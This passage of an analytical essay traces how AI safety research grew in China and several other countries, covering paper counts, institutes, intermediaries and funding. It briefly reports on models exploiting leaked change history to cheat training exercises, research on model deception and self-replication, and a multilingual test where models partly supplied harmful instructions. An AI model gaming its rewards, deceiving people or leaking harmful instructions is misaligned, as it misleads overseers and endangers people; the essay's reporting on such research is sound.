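The association also did little testing. Some of its members test models for problems ranging from output that might harm China's image to advice on making dangerous chemicals, but Singer and colleagues found the quality of these tests hard to judge. CAICT has continued testing, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that it invited Chinese companies to register for a new round. The association's most visible domestic achievement so far may be a session at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, it was the conference's first plenary on AI safety, and the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there that AI could help people misuse chemical,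 biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

### Counting the papers

Concordia AI also provides the main figures on Chinese research output. Its spring report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), found nearly 15 technical papers a month on "frontier AI safety" over the previous six months and named 11 key research groups. The 2026 edition appeared in July, and EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives its main numbers. The Cognitive Revolution describes the online database that goes with it.

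| Period | Papers a month | Key groups | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | A couple | – | Database |
| Six months to May 2024 | Nearly 15 | 11 | 2024 report |
| June 2025 | About 36 | – | 2026 report |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28, of which 20 at universities | 2026 report |
| Mid-2026 | 50–60 | – | Database |

China's output of AI safety papers roughly quadrupled in a little over two years, from nearly 15 a month to 57. The Shanghai AI Laboratory contributed to about one paper in ten. The podcast's host guesses that the United States and other English-speaking countries produce between 50 and a few hundred such papers a month.

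Concordia counts only "frontier" papers, meaning work on the most advanced systems, so its count is much narrower than the Emerging Technology Observatory's, which works out at about 94 Chinese articles a month. Its 2024 examples include making models forget dangerous knowledge, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests of whether a model seeks power. Deciding which papers qualify takes judgment, though, and Concordia's staff have spent years trying to make this field grow. The jump from a couple of papers a month in 2023 to nearly 15 by the following winter is suspiciously steep. Output may really have surged after the extinction statement and Bletchley, or the database and the 2024 report may define frontier work differently. Monthly counts also fluctuate because researchers hurry to finish papers before conference deadlines.

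The subjects of Chinese safety papers are more informative than their number, which doesn't measure quality. Chinese groups have published on whether models can copy themselves to other machines, how to test them for deception, and models that behave acceptably without any internal sense of right and wrong. At an event in Shanghai in July 2026, the host saw a presentation on "mixture of experts" models, which split their work among many specialised parts and use only a few of them for each request. The researchers proposed confining dangerous knowledge to particular parts, which a developer could then switch off or remove. An American company, AE Studio, had been developing a similar method with Anthropic. The host could find no published version of the Chinese work, so it would be missing from any count of papers.

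### Standards, safety teams and speeches in 2026

By 2026 AI safety was also becoming ordinary work for Chinese officials and companies. An official expert group chaired by Zhou Bowen first met on 31 March. *AI Safety in China #26* reports that Zhou asked the group to anticipate frontier risks, and that its vice-chairs include people from the national computer emergency team and a research institute of the police ministry. Four days later TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, listed the safety of AI agents among its priorities for the year. TC260's risk framework already covered AI systems that help with weapons of mass destruction or copy themselves without permission, according to *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk*. The same post notes that China's 2025 national emergency plan groups AI security incidents with earthquakes and epidemics.

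In July, Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference himself for the first time. He said that safeguards against loss of control had to improve faster, and called for monitoring and early-warning systems to "keep AI under human control". One contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech thought it was too early to know whether such signals would speed up technical research or only increase the government's control over the industry. In November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went further and warned that AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), said that no Chinese outlet of comparable authority had used such strong language about existential risk. The article didn't call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than policy.

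In October, ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, announced a safety department in Seed, its AI research unit. Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) relays a report that no other frontier laboratory in China had one. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) puts the first hiring round at 10 researchers. This plan resembles Lao Mein's proposal to hire ten graduates for alignment work, though ByteDance has its own commercial reasons.

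DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess the risks of one of its models. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) explains that DeepSeek had no power to review, revise or veto the findings, and that the two sides fixed the fee in advance. DeepSeek still chose and paid its tester, as companies do with their auditors. The commission meant that a leading Chinese laboratory now trusted Concordia's technical judgement enough to pay for it. Thorbecke (2026), in the Bloomberg column *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that Chinese AI companies are finding it harder to treat safety as a sideshow.

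### Who linked the two sides

The same few people appear throughout this history, and they held unusual positions in China before they became involved in AI safety.

| Who | Standing in China | Links abroad | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Turing Award winner; runs one of the country's best undergraduate science programmes; received a public letter of praise from Xi | Convenes the International Dialogues | Warned in Shanghai in 2024 that AI could eliminate humanity |
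| Xue Lan | Advises the State Council, China's cabinet | Co-wrote an article in *Science* on extreme AI risks | Chaired the body behind the 2021 norms |
| Fu Ying | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | Long-running talks with American think tanks | Presented CnAISDA to the world |
| Zeng Yi | Professor; sits on a national AI governance committee | Briefed the UN Security Council | Leads the Beijing municipal institute |
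| Concordia AI's staff | Work with the Shanghai AI Laboratory and DeepSeek | Helped write the *International AI Safety Report* | Test models and track Chinese research |

Yao and Zeng are intermediaries in the full sense, since both Chinese computer scientists and Western researchers who worry about AI respect them. Xue and Fu fit more loosely, because they aren't machine learning researchers and their influence is with officials. But probably none of the four had the connections inside EA that 80,000 Hours required, so a search for the people Lao Mein found missing would have missed all of them.

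They also avoided most of the trouble that Merry's activists had with suspicious neighbours, because it is hard to accuse a former vice minister of working for foreign donors. Xue could put human control of AI into a ministry's document because he was already advising the government on technology. A graduate back from a fellowship in Berkeley could not have done that, even with the same arguments and better knowledge of the literature.

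Concordia's staff had connections in Western AI safety first and had to earn a reputation in China, which they did by producing work Chinese institutions wanted. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, they worked with the Shanghai AI Laboratory to write China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose AI, then contributed to a technical report that tested more than 20 models across seven kinds of risk. They also share information abroad. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks*, reports that a delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's headquarters in October.

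### What they changed in the ideas

In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), the political scientist Amitav Acharya argues that foreign ideas take hold mainly through the efforts of local actors, who connect an idea to something their society already believes and remove the parts that don't fit. He calls this process localization, and objects to accounts in which enlightened outsiders teach and locals either learn or resist. Localization works best when the idea would strengthen existing institutions, and when its local champions are influential and don't look like agents of outside powers.

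Acharya's cases come from ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. In the 1990s ASEAN took up "common security", a European idea from the Cold War that rivals become safer by cooperating, and adapted it into a regional forum for talks with few binding duties. This format suited governments used to informal consultation. In 1998 Thailand proposed that members be freer to comment on one another's internal affairs. The proposal had foreign backing too, but it conflicted with the principle of non-interference, and ASEAN rejected most of it.

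In China, AI safety could build on an existing local belief that development and safety deserve equal weight, which was already in the 2023 rules. In a 2024 speech, Zhou Bowen presented this belief as a "45-degree line" on a graph with capability on one axis and safety on the other, where a responsible developer raises both at the same rate. The idea gives safety researchers a reason to request more money whenever models improve, and it doesn't require anyone to stop building. According to the host, Chinese researchers readily admit that their country is currently below the line.

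At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI developers voluntarily agreed to publish the level of risk at which they would take protective action. Only one Chinese company signed at the time, and two more did later. But an industry alliance guided by China's industry ministry then wrote a domestic version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The Cognitive Revolution podcast found that the Chinese signatories of the Seoul promises never published their frameworks. The host's best guess was that companies and officials both regard setting standards as the government's job.

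Most of what the Chinese advocates dropped had come from Western AI safety's own subculture. The host asked a professor who publishes on AI safety whether colleagues compare their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch. The professor said they didn't, and wondered whether Americans really do. The professor's circle also hadn't read the "AI 2027" scenario, because it was "too political". The advocates didn't need to appeal to altruism either, an approach Lao Mein had thought was bound to fail.

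They also dropped the proposal to slow down. Lee (2026) reports in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that when American AI leaders renewed the proposal in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering". Xi and Donald Trump agreed that month to a dialogue on superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither government promised restraint. Some advocates also reject the Western worry about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Fu disagreed with the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find.

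Acharya's theory is easy to apply in hindsight, since one can say that any idea that survived was grafted and any that didn't was pruned. Still, it gives reason to expect that a call to slow down would fail in a country whose leaders want growth, as happened in China. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) draws a similar lesson from climate policy, which China took up in earnest once its leaders saw warming as their own problem. Chan thinks AI safety must likewise become a domestic priority and cannot succeed as a foreign demand.

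Local adaptation can also leave little of the original. China Media Project warns that the Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI and constrain what Chinese scientists and companies can do. A cynic could read "loss of control" in Xi's speech as the Party's fear of losing control over society. The podcast's host thought this reading was incomplete but not wrong. It is clearly wrong for the papers on self-replication and deception, because they are about how models behave.

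### Would the research have come anyway?

One can explain this growth almost without mentioning intermediaries. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Chinese companies built rivals, and the new models behaved in ways that needed explaining and fixing. Chinese computer scientists read English and can download any Western paper on the day it appears. At one big Chinese technology company, an AI agent writes a daily report on American discussions of AI safety. Regulators, who are in touch with companies weekly and sometimes daily, wanted tests. ByteDance justified its new team by citing its models' growing capabilities and didn't mention an international dialogue.

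Singer and colleagues give the intermediaries a large role, but they think the government backed CnAISDA mostly because it wanted to take part in international discussions. If they are right, the government would have wanted a similar body after Britain and America created theirs, no matter who proposed it.

Timing rules out some of the explanations. Output had reached nearly 15 papers a month by the winter of 2023–24. The Third Plenum took place in July 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, which drew worldwide attention to Chinese AI and made it a priority for Chinese leaders, came out in January 2025. So neither the Party's endorsement nor CnAISDA can have caused the first surge of research, which came before both. The remaining explanations are capable models, the 2023 regulations and the international statements. These all arrived within about a year of one another, so paper counts can't separate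 their effects.

The content of the research is better evidence. If only companies and censors had created demand, most Chinese safety papers would presumably be about keeping chatbots polite and politically reliable. Many are, but dozens a month deal with risks that first worried people in Berkeley and London, often using the same concepts. Somebody had to make those subjects respectable for a Chinese doctoral student. The student can learn how to test a model for deception from a downloaded paper, but the student's supervisor needs some other assurance that this is a sensible way to spend three years, which a warning from Yao might provide.

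The influence of intermediaries is also easier to see in institutions than in paper counts. In July 2026 Tsinghua's College of AI launched an AI safety hub. Speakers at the launch named two co-working spaces for AI safety, Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London, as models, and their slides included credits to Western groups such as Apollo Research, METR and Redwood Research. A European professor who is moving to Beijing sits on the founding board. Commercial pressure alone is unlikely to have produced a university hub modeled on Western co-working spaces.

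I therefore expect that without these people, China would still have had a good deal of safety research by 2026, but more of it would have been on reliability and content, and less on loss of control.

### What the growth leaves out

Much of this activity has little to do with losing control of AI. A report from a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced systems might escape control but made this a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon (summarised in *AI Safety in China #24*). The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes a common belief in Beijing that the authorities could simply pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest those responsible. jacquesthibs has the impression that people at Chinese AI companies now expect AI to match humans but not to far surpass them, which would make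 it easier to be confident that the authorities could stop it.

The growing number of papers has not yet made Chinese models much safer against loss of control. In May 2026, Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. Chinese models are also easier to talk into harmful answers than the best American ones. According to The Cognitive Revolution, most of that gap comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, and the other American companies look much more like the Chinese ones.

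Safety teams inside the companies are small. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) estimate that each of the main companies has 5 to 10 people working on alignment and reducing harm. If there are ten such companies, the total is 50 to 100 people. In 2023, Lao Mein guessed that the whole country had fewer than 10 technical alignment researchers. Both numbers are guesses by people trying to build the field. CMLKevin and Sun run one of China's larger AI safety communities, and employees of the laboratories often take their courses. These employees told them that project leads prefer to assign senior researchers to making models more capable, and that companies think slowing development is too costly.

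CMLKevin and Sun want to work on the exercises that companies use to train models by trial and error. A badly designed exercise teaches a model to cheat. They write that in two-thirds of the exercises Xiaomi released with one of its models, the project's change history leaked information to the model. A model that finds the answer there gets full marks without solving the problem. CMLKevin and Sun propose to send staff into the laboratories to find and repair such faults, and are asking for donations and for advice from experienced Western researchers.

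Independent AI safety researchers in China may have trouble finding funding. EconoTimes cites Nick Corvino, who wrote in ChinaTalk that they have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Chinese charities received about 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but nobody has worked out how much reached AI safety. The law on overseas non-profits is also an obstacle to foreign grants. A researcher with an unpopular idea therefore needs support from a professor or a company, whereas in California one wealthy donor might be enough.

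In 2026, a writer who lives between London and Beijing complained that China still has no hub that draws people as Berkeley does. The writer knew of Concordia and Zeng's institute in Beijing, but conceded that such places might be too new to have become one. The writer proposed a residential programme at a leading Chinese university, where students would live together, train, and go straight into jobs. Tsinghua's hub could grow into something like this, since its founders want to send students abroad and host foreign residents.

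### The 2023 prediction

Lao Mein was nearly right about the state of the field in April 2023. A couple of frontier safety papers a month is very little for a country the size of China. But 11 key groups had formed or turned to the subject by May 2024, and universities don't hire that many professors in a year. So most of the people who would build the field must already have had jobs at Chinese institutions, where a search of EA forums couldn't find them.

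The prediction depended on field-builders carrying on as before, but they didn't. Professors and a retired diplomat did much of the field-building, and Concordia moved from introducing people to AI safety to writing standards and testing models. So the field's growth doesn't refute the prediction, although anyone who took it to mean that China would still have no field in 2028 was wrong.

A shortage of people who know both EA and China can't have been the main thing holding the research back. Such people were still scarce in 2026, yet by then China had 28 key research groups. Lao Mein also argued that the field needed status and salaries and that officials would listen to respected scientists. That argument has held up much better. Yao provided some of the status, and universities paid most of the salaries.

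The shortage of intermediaries is still an obstacle for people outside the universities and big companies. CMLKevin and Sun have students, contacts in several laboratories and a specific technical plan. But a Western funder would need someone to judge the plan, check those contacts and find a legal way to pay them, much as with CSAGI in 2023.

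## Comparing countries by language and by closeness to Western networks

China is too unusual to show how much language matters, because its politics, size and strong AI industry also set it apart from the countries where AI safety began. Working in English usually goes together with knowing people in the Western organisations that fund and publish AI safety research, but smaller countries help to separate the two. If language were the main constraint, the field should grow in English-speaking countries even where people have few such contacts, and struggle elsewhere even where people have good ones.

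In the table below, English counts as a working language if universities and ministries use it every day, even if much of the population doesn't speak it, as in India and Nigeria. A country counts as near if people active there have worked with established Western AI safety organisations and a Western AI safety funder supports a group there.

| | Near Western AI safety networks | Far from them |
|---|---|---|
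| English is a working language | Singapore, the Philippines | India, Nigeria, most of Kenya |
| People mostly work in another language | France | South Korea |

Kenya straddles the two columns because one group there has substantial Western funding. China in 2023 would have joined South Korea.

### Singapore

Singapore's government took an early interest. In September 2018 its Centre for Strategic Futures held a three-day workshop with two Cambridge research centres, one of which studies existential risk. *A Shared Fate* (Kong, Harjani and Lim, 2019) describes officials, academics and people from industry discussing existential risks alongside AI governance. In October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out, two state bodies began funding a Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University with a S$50 million grant. The centre now does the technical work of the country's AI safety institute.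 According to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page, the centre aims to train 100 researchers in "digital trust", which covers data sharing as well as AI. Much of the grant therefore had little to do with loss of control, but it created a local employer for AI safety researchers.

An essay on the EA Forum proposed a Singaporean hub for AI safety before one existed. Its author guessed that a thriving hub would cut the risk from AI by 30% if the most transformative AI came mainly from Asia, by 20% if it came from elsewhere but Asian awareness of the risk proved necessary, and by 5% otherwise. The author gave these scenarios chances of 20%, 40% and 40%, so the expected reduction was:

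0.2 × 30% + 0.4 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 16%

The author had very little confidence in any of these inputs, and a reader asked whether a hub in China would be worth more. The practical reasoning has held up better than the number calculated from the inputs. Most Singaporeans who worried about AI lived abroad, and the author expected a hub to bring them home. English would help by letting foreigners get the hub started.

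Miro Plueckebaum, the foreigner who founded the Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), is an intermediary with experience in both the West and Asia. SCAI's *Miro Plueckebaum* (2025), a conference biography, lists jobs at an Oxford AI governance group, at Conjecture in London, and at ByteDance in Singapore and Beijing. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Miro Pluckebaum* adds a degree from a college at Tsinghua. The speakers SASH announced for its launch party included people from FAR.AI, Truthful AI and Apart Research, all part of the Western AI safety scene.

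Western money also helped the hub. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $336,000 for it from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and long-standing donor to AI safety. In 2026 the hub advertised a fellowship with a stipend of S$5,000 a month, free housing and up to US$30,000 of computing per project. SASH's *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship applications open* (2026) names mentors from Oxford, the National University of Singapore, Tsinghua and Fudan. Chinese and Western researchers can work together in Singapore without moving to each other's countries, which avoids some of the suspicion such moves attract.

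The hub has also built a prototype for inference verification, which checks that an AI system's output came from the model and computation its operator declared. Governments could use something like it to check compliance with an AI agreement without having to trust one another. The prototype attracted attention at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Neo Research, a project that began at the hub, published an audit of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model.

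Singapore's civil servants also act as intermediaries, and the state pays them for it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) grew out of an April 2025 meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) updated it with contributors from 13 countries. Five of the 14 steering committee members work in China, including Andrew Yao and Xue Lan. Four of the seven secretariat members work for the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency in charge of the safety institute. The document covers loss of control in some detail, including the need for tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

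The government is also creating paid work for people who can test models. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes a programme to accredit companies that look for weaknesses in other companies' AI products. An IMDA subsidiary runs the programme and expects hospitals, banks and employers to need such testers. Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development, described a region that is keen to adopt AI but is only now becoming aware of how large the risks are (*Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*). A government with that view has commercial reasons to pay for testing.

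In July 2026, FAR.AI, an American non-profit that does technical safety research, opened its first foreign office, in Singapore, where it already had government partners. According to the press release, *FAR.AI Establishes First International Office in Singapore* (2026), it is working with the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) to study how chatbots persuade people, and has worked with the country's cybersecurity agency on AI agents. The release doesn't say how many people the office employs.

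### Testing models in ten languages

Singapore's institute has also led a safety test in other countries' languages, working with government bodies from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). The partners started with about 700 English prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards. They translated these into nine languages, including Korean, French, Kiswahili and Telugu, and gave them to two open models. A third model judged the answers, and people who knew each language checked its decisions.

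Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, though the results stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English ones. In Kiswahili, Malay and several other languages, a model might begin with a warning and then supply part of the harmful instructions, a failure that was easy to miss. In Korean, French and Japanese, models tended to evade politely rather than refuse bluntly, so reviewers had to decide whether an evasion counted as a refusal. The scores are only rough indications because Vij and colleagues ran each test once for most languages and had few reviewers, and both models are now old.

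The arrangement matters more here than the scores. A participating institute was useful because its staff knew a language that the others didn't, so language, usually an obstacle, was an advantage. Kenya contributed despite having far less money and computing power than Japan or Britain.

Telugu has tens of millions of speakers in India, but India did not take part. The institutes that did were in other countries and already employed people who knew Telugu.

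### India, Nigeria and Kenya

India has a large English-speaking technical workforce, and its government joins international discussions. An official from the IT ministry contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, and Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* covers a session in New Delhi on what countries that don't build the leading models can do about safety. But attending meetings creates few research posts, and the law on foreign contributions makes it hard for Western donors to fund more. As a result, Indian engineers who know the alignment research may still find no employer who wants that knowledge.

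Nigeria has even less. An organiser in Ibadan who helps to run courses with AI Safety Nigeria found that most participants had never come across arguments about catastrophic risk from AI and wanted to know why nobody had raised the subject with them before. The organiser builds language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin English, and also holds an appointment with the UN's telecommunications agency. Someone with that background could explain local problems to Western researchers and AI safety research to Nigerian officials. But the organiser estimates that no more than about ten people in Africa work on AI safety, mostly alongside other jobs, and there is almost no funding.

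That estimate is probably too low, because some African work is hard to see even from within the continent. A reader told the organiser about several groups, including the Centre for AI Security and Access, which the organiser hadn't heard of. The Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $325,000 for the centre in 2025. The organiser didn't know about it because nobody had introduced them, not because of a language barrier.

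Groups far from London and California can still get Western money. The ILINA Program, a Kenyan research group, appears on the same list with $369,000, which is more than Singapore's hub and about eleven times the total of the three grants that the Buenos Aires hub reports. ILINA's money goes through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an American charity that receives grants on behalf of groups abroad. Koskinen found no Japanese organisation that could do this for local researchers. Such an arrangement costs much less than building a field.

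Kenya's government has shown interest too. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* lists the country among those with an AI safety institute or an equivalent. Stephanie Kasaon contributed to both the ten-language test and the 2026 Singapore Consensus. It is unclear whether the Kenyan state pays anyone to do safety research full time. If it doesn't, ILINA depends on foreign donors much as the Latin American groups do.

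### The Philippines

Philippine organisers have won politicians' attention but little funding. Several of them trained in Western programmes. According to Luma's *Intro to AI Safety Talk*, Kyle Reynoso designed an interpretability course for WhiteBox Research, which trains people in the Philippines and nearby countries, and held a fellowship at Pivotal Research. Lexley Villasis, the president of AI Safety Diliman, has done research through AI Safety Camp. UP Intelligent Systems Center's *Making the case for working on AI safety and governance* (2026) describes Lenz Dagohoy as a co-founder of Safe AI Philippines, an organisation with much the same leaders, and as a convenor of a local policy group.

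Fellows in AI Safety Diliman's accelerator complete a policy project. Manila Bulletin's *Philippine researchers push for contextual AI governance* (2026) describes one project on how chatbots handle questions about the impeachment of Vice President Sara Duterte, and another on how AI is changing call centres and other outsourced office work. That industry employed 1.57 million people in 2023, so a project about it can interest politicians without an argument about the distant future.

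One fellow, Yanro Ferrer, also drafts bills for a member of the House of Representatives. In *AI legislation taking a wrong turn in the Philippines* (Inquirer, 2026), Ferrer and the lawyer Edsel Tupaz argue that Congress is copying a European law written for countries with their own AI developers. The bills before Congress give some duties to providers of AI and others to those who deploy it. Ferrer and Tupaz describe a lending company that does both, because it supplies its credit-scoring model to banks and also uses it on its own customers. They would attach the duties to actions instead. The company would face an audit when it supplied the model to a bank, and would have to give a borrower an explanation when it refused a loan.

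Ferrer's work also brought the phrase "catastrophic risks of AI" into a House resolution that sought safety standards, though the resolution doesn't bind any company. Safe AI Philippines' *Building compute governance capacity for the Philippines Pax Silica hub* (2026) calls this the first such mention. Safe AI Philippines is one of ten civil society groups advising the House working group on a proposed AI law. Two University of the Philippines researchers also attended the working group's meeting on 13 July, and one of them presented a brief, according to UP-CIDS's *DSPPP submits policy brief on AI governance to House of Representatives* (2026).

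The organisers have also found technical work that foreigners had overlooked. The Philippines is negotiating to host a centre for Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains, and may end up with many advanced chips. Philippine export rules rate a chip mainly by its speed at 64-bit arithmetic, a very precise kind that AI models hardly use. Safe AI Philippines calculates that Nvidia's H100 scores about 20 and the newer B200, which is better for AI, about 12. Controls begin at 70, so neither chip is covered. The group thinks officials could correct this without a new law.

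It asked donors for between $10,000 and $50,000 to audit these rules and brief the officials, mostly so that volunteers could work more hours. Kairos supports AI Safety Diliman, and BERI receives its grants. As far as the organisers report, the Philippine government pays nothing for the expert advice it gets. The organisers may not be available in three years if they have to earn a living elsewhere.

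### France

France does most of its public business in French, but its AI safety groups are close to the British and American ones. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists $311,000 for SaferAI, a Paris organisation that works on risk management, although $111,000 depended on matching gifts from other donors. ML4Good, a short residential course, began in France before spreading to other countries, and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris works on research, teaching and policy. These groups also supply people who can work with both the French and English-speaking sides. Two SaferAI staff contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus, as did someone from INRIA, the national computer science institute.

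The French government wanted some of this work. It hosted the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and took part in the ten-language test. France also has a developer, Mistral, whose models testers can examine, and the test included one of them. Having a different language clearly hasn't kept France out. But French researchers can usually read English papers and reach London by train in a morning, so the French case is weak evidence about places where English is weak and the nearest AI safety office is a long flight away.

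### South Korea

South Korea is a harder test for the language explanation, and its government started the country's AI safety work. The Korea AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024. According to the OECD, the country's AI law gives the institute a legal basis and describes its purpose as protecting people's lives and property. South Korea's intermediaries are officials and public researchers rather than members of the effective altruism movement. Two of the institute's staff contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and the institute has worked with Singapore's institute to test whether AI agents leak data during routine tasks.

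Much of the institute's work comes from a national contest. The Korea Times (2025) reported that the science ministry had chosen five teams of companies to build Korean AI models, with about 200 billion won ($136 million) for chips, data and staff. The plan was to drop one team every six months until two remained. The first round removed two teams, and Money Today (2026) reported in August that the other three had all survived the second. The institute checks each contestant's model for safety as well as performance in every round. Its evaluators therefore know they will have more models to test in six months, which a short foreign grant can't guarantee.

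Regular work does not guarantee strong safety work. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) found that South Korea's institute had evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, none of them before release. South Korea has no legal channel for pre-release tests, whereas Britain's institute had tested an OpenAI model on a simulated company network before the public could use it. South Korea publishes results more openly than most countries. It named Kakao's Kanana in the evaluation described in MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise*. The ten-language report names its two models but doesn't show which model got which scores.

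Korea AISI's aims could also conflict. *Creating a Better Future with Safe and Trustworthy AI* lists helping Korean AI companies compete and expand abroad as one of them. If an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw in a model that the state paid for, the ministry may not welcome the finding. Japan's institute has much the same problem.

### Who wanted the work, and who paid

| Country | Main intermediaries | Who wanted the work | Who pays |
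|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hub founder, civil servants | Government, companies that need testers | State, Western donors |
| South Korea | Institute staff | Science ministry | State |
| France | Staff of Paris safety groups | Government | State, Western donors |
| Kenya | ILINA, participants in joint tests | Government, to some extent | Mainly a Western donor |
| Philippines | Organisers trained in Western programmes | Legislators | Small Western grants, volunteers |
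| India | Policy researchers, officials | Ministry, in international talks | No clear source |
| Nigeria | A few organisers | Nobody with a budget | Almost nobody |

Whether a country uses English doesn't predict where the jobs are. South Korea has steady paid work, while Nigeria has almost none, although its working language is English. France has also done better than India. English can still make it easier to recruit from abroad. Singapore, for example, could attract foreign staff without asking them to learn Mandarin or Malay.

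Closeness to Western networks explains the differences between countries somewhat better than language does. It brought money to Singapore, France and one Kenyan group, and it gave the Philippine organisers training they couldn't easily have found at home. But the Philippines has hardly any salaries despite its good contacts, and South Korea has salaries despite having few contacts among Western field-builders.

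Funded demand for safety work is the explanation that best fits the cases. A ministry that needs evaluations has to employ people who can do them, and those people can then train others. The Philippines shows that politicians' interest isn't enough to start this process. Japan's institute has a large state budget, but that money doesn't reach the country's volunteers, who are unpaid. A field strategy like the one Ajay wants for Japan may help mainly by giving a government a way to decide what to buy.

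In Singapore and South Korea, the state set up centres before much of the present activity began, which supports the view that demand was a cause. But the 2018 workshop may have helped to interest Singapore's officials in this research, in which case intermediaries came before the demand.

Wealth is a more serious difficulty, because Singapore, South Korea and France are rich and the other four countries are not. Rich countries can afford safety institutes, universities and well-paid engineers, so the comparison can't separate a government's demand for AI safety from its ability to pay for research of any kind. Population also distorts the comparison, since fifty researchers would make Singapore a notable hub but would be hard to find among India's much larger population.

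With only seven countries, a coincidence can also look like a pattern. Suppose an irrelevant trait belongs to three of the seven at random. There are 35 ways to choose three countries from seven, so the trait has a 1 in 35 chance of matching exactly the three with state-funded work. Someone who tested twelve independent traits of this kind would have about a 29% chance of finding at least one perfect match (1 − (34/35)^12).

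The record also overrepresents successes. FAR.AI issued a press release about its office, and Safe AI Philippines described its achievements in a request for donations. A reading group in Lagos or Pune that dissolved after four meetings probably left no trace. Accounts in English will miss groups that write only in Korean or French, so South Korea and France may look more dependent on their governments than they are.

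The Philippines could soon provide a better test. Safe AI Philippines has proposed that the new law create an AI Resilience Institute to audit systems and set standards. If Congress funds it, the country will gain a paying employer while its language, wealth and foreign contacts stay about the same. If trained Filipinos then stay in the field, and universities and companies start hiring them too, that would be evidence that demand was what had been missing. Paid posts at the institute alone would be little evidence of this.
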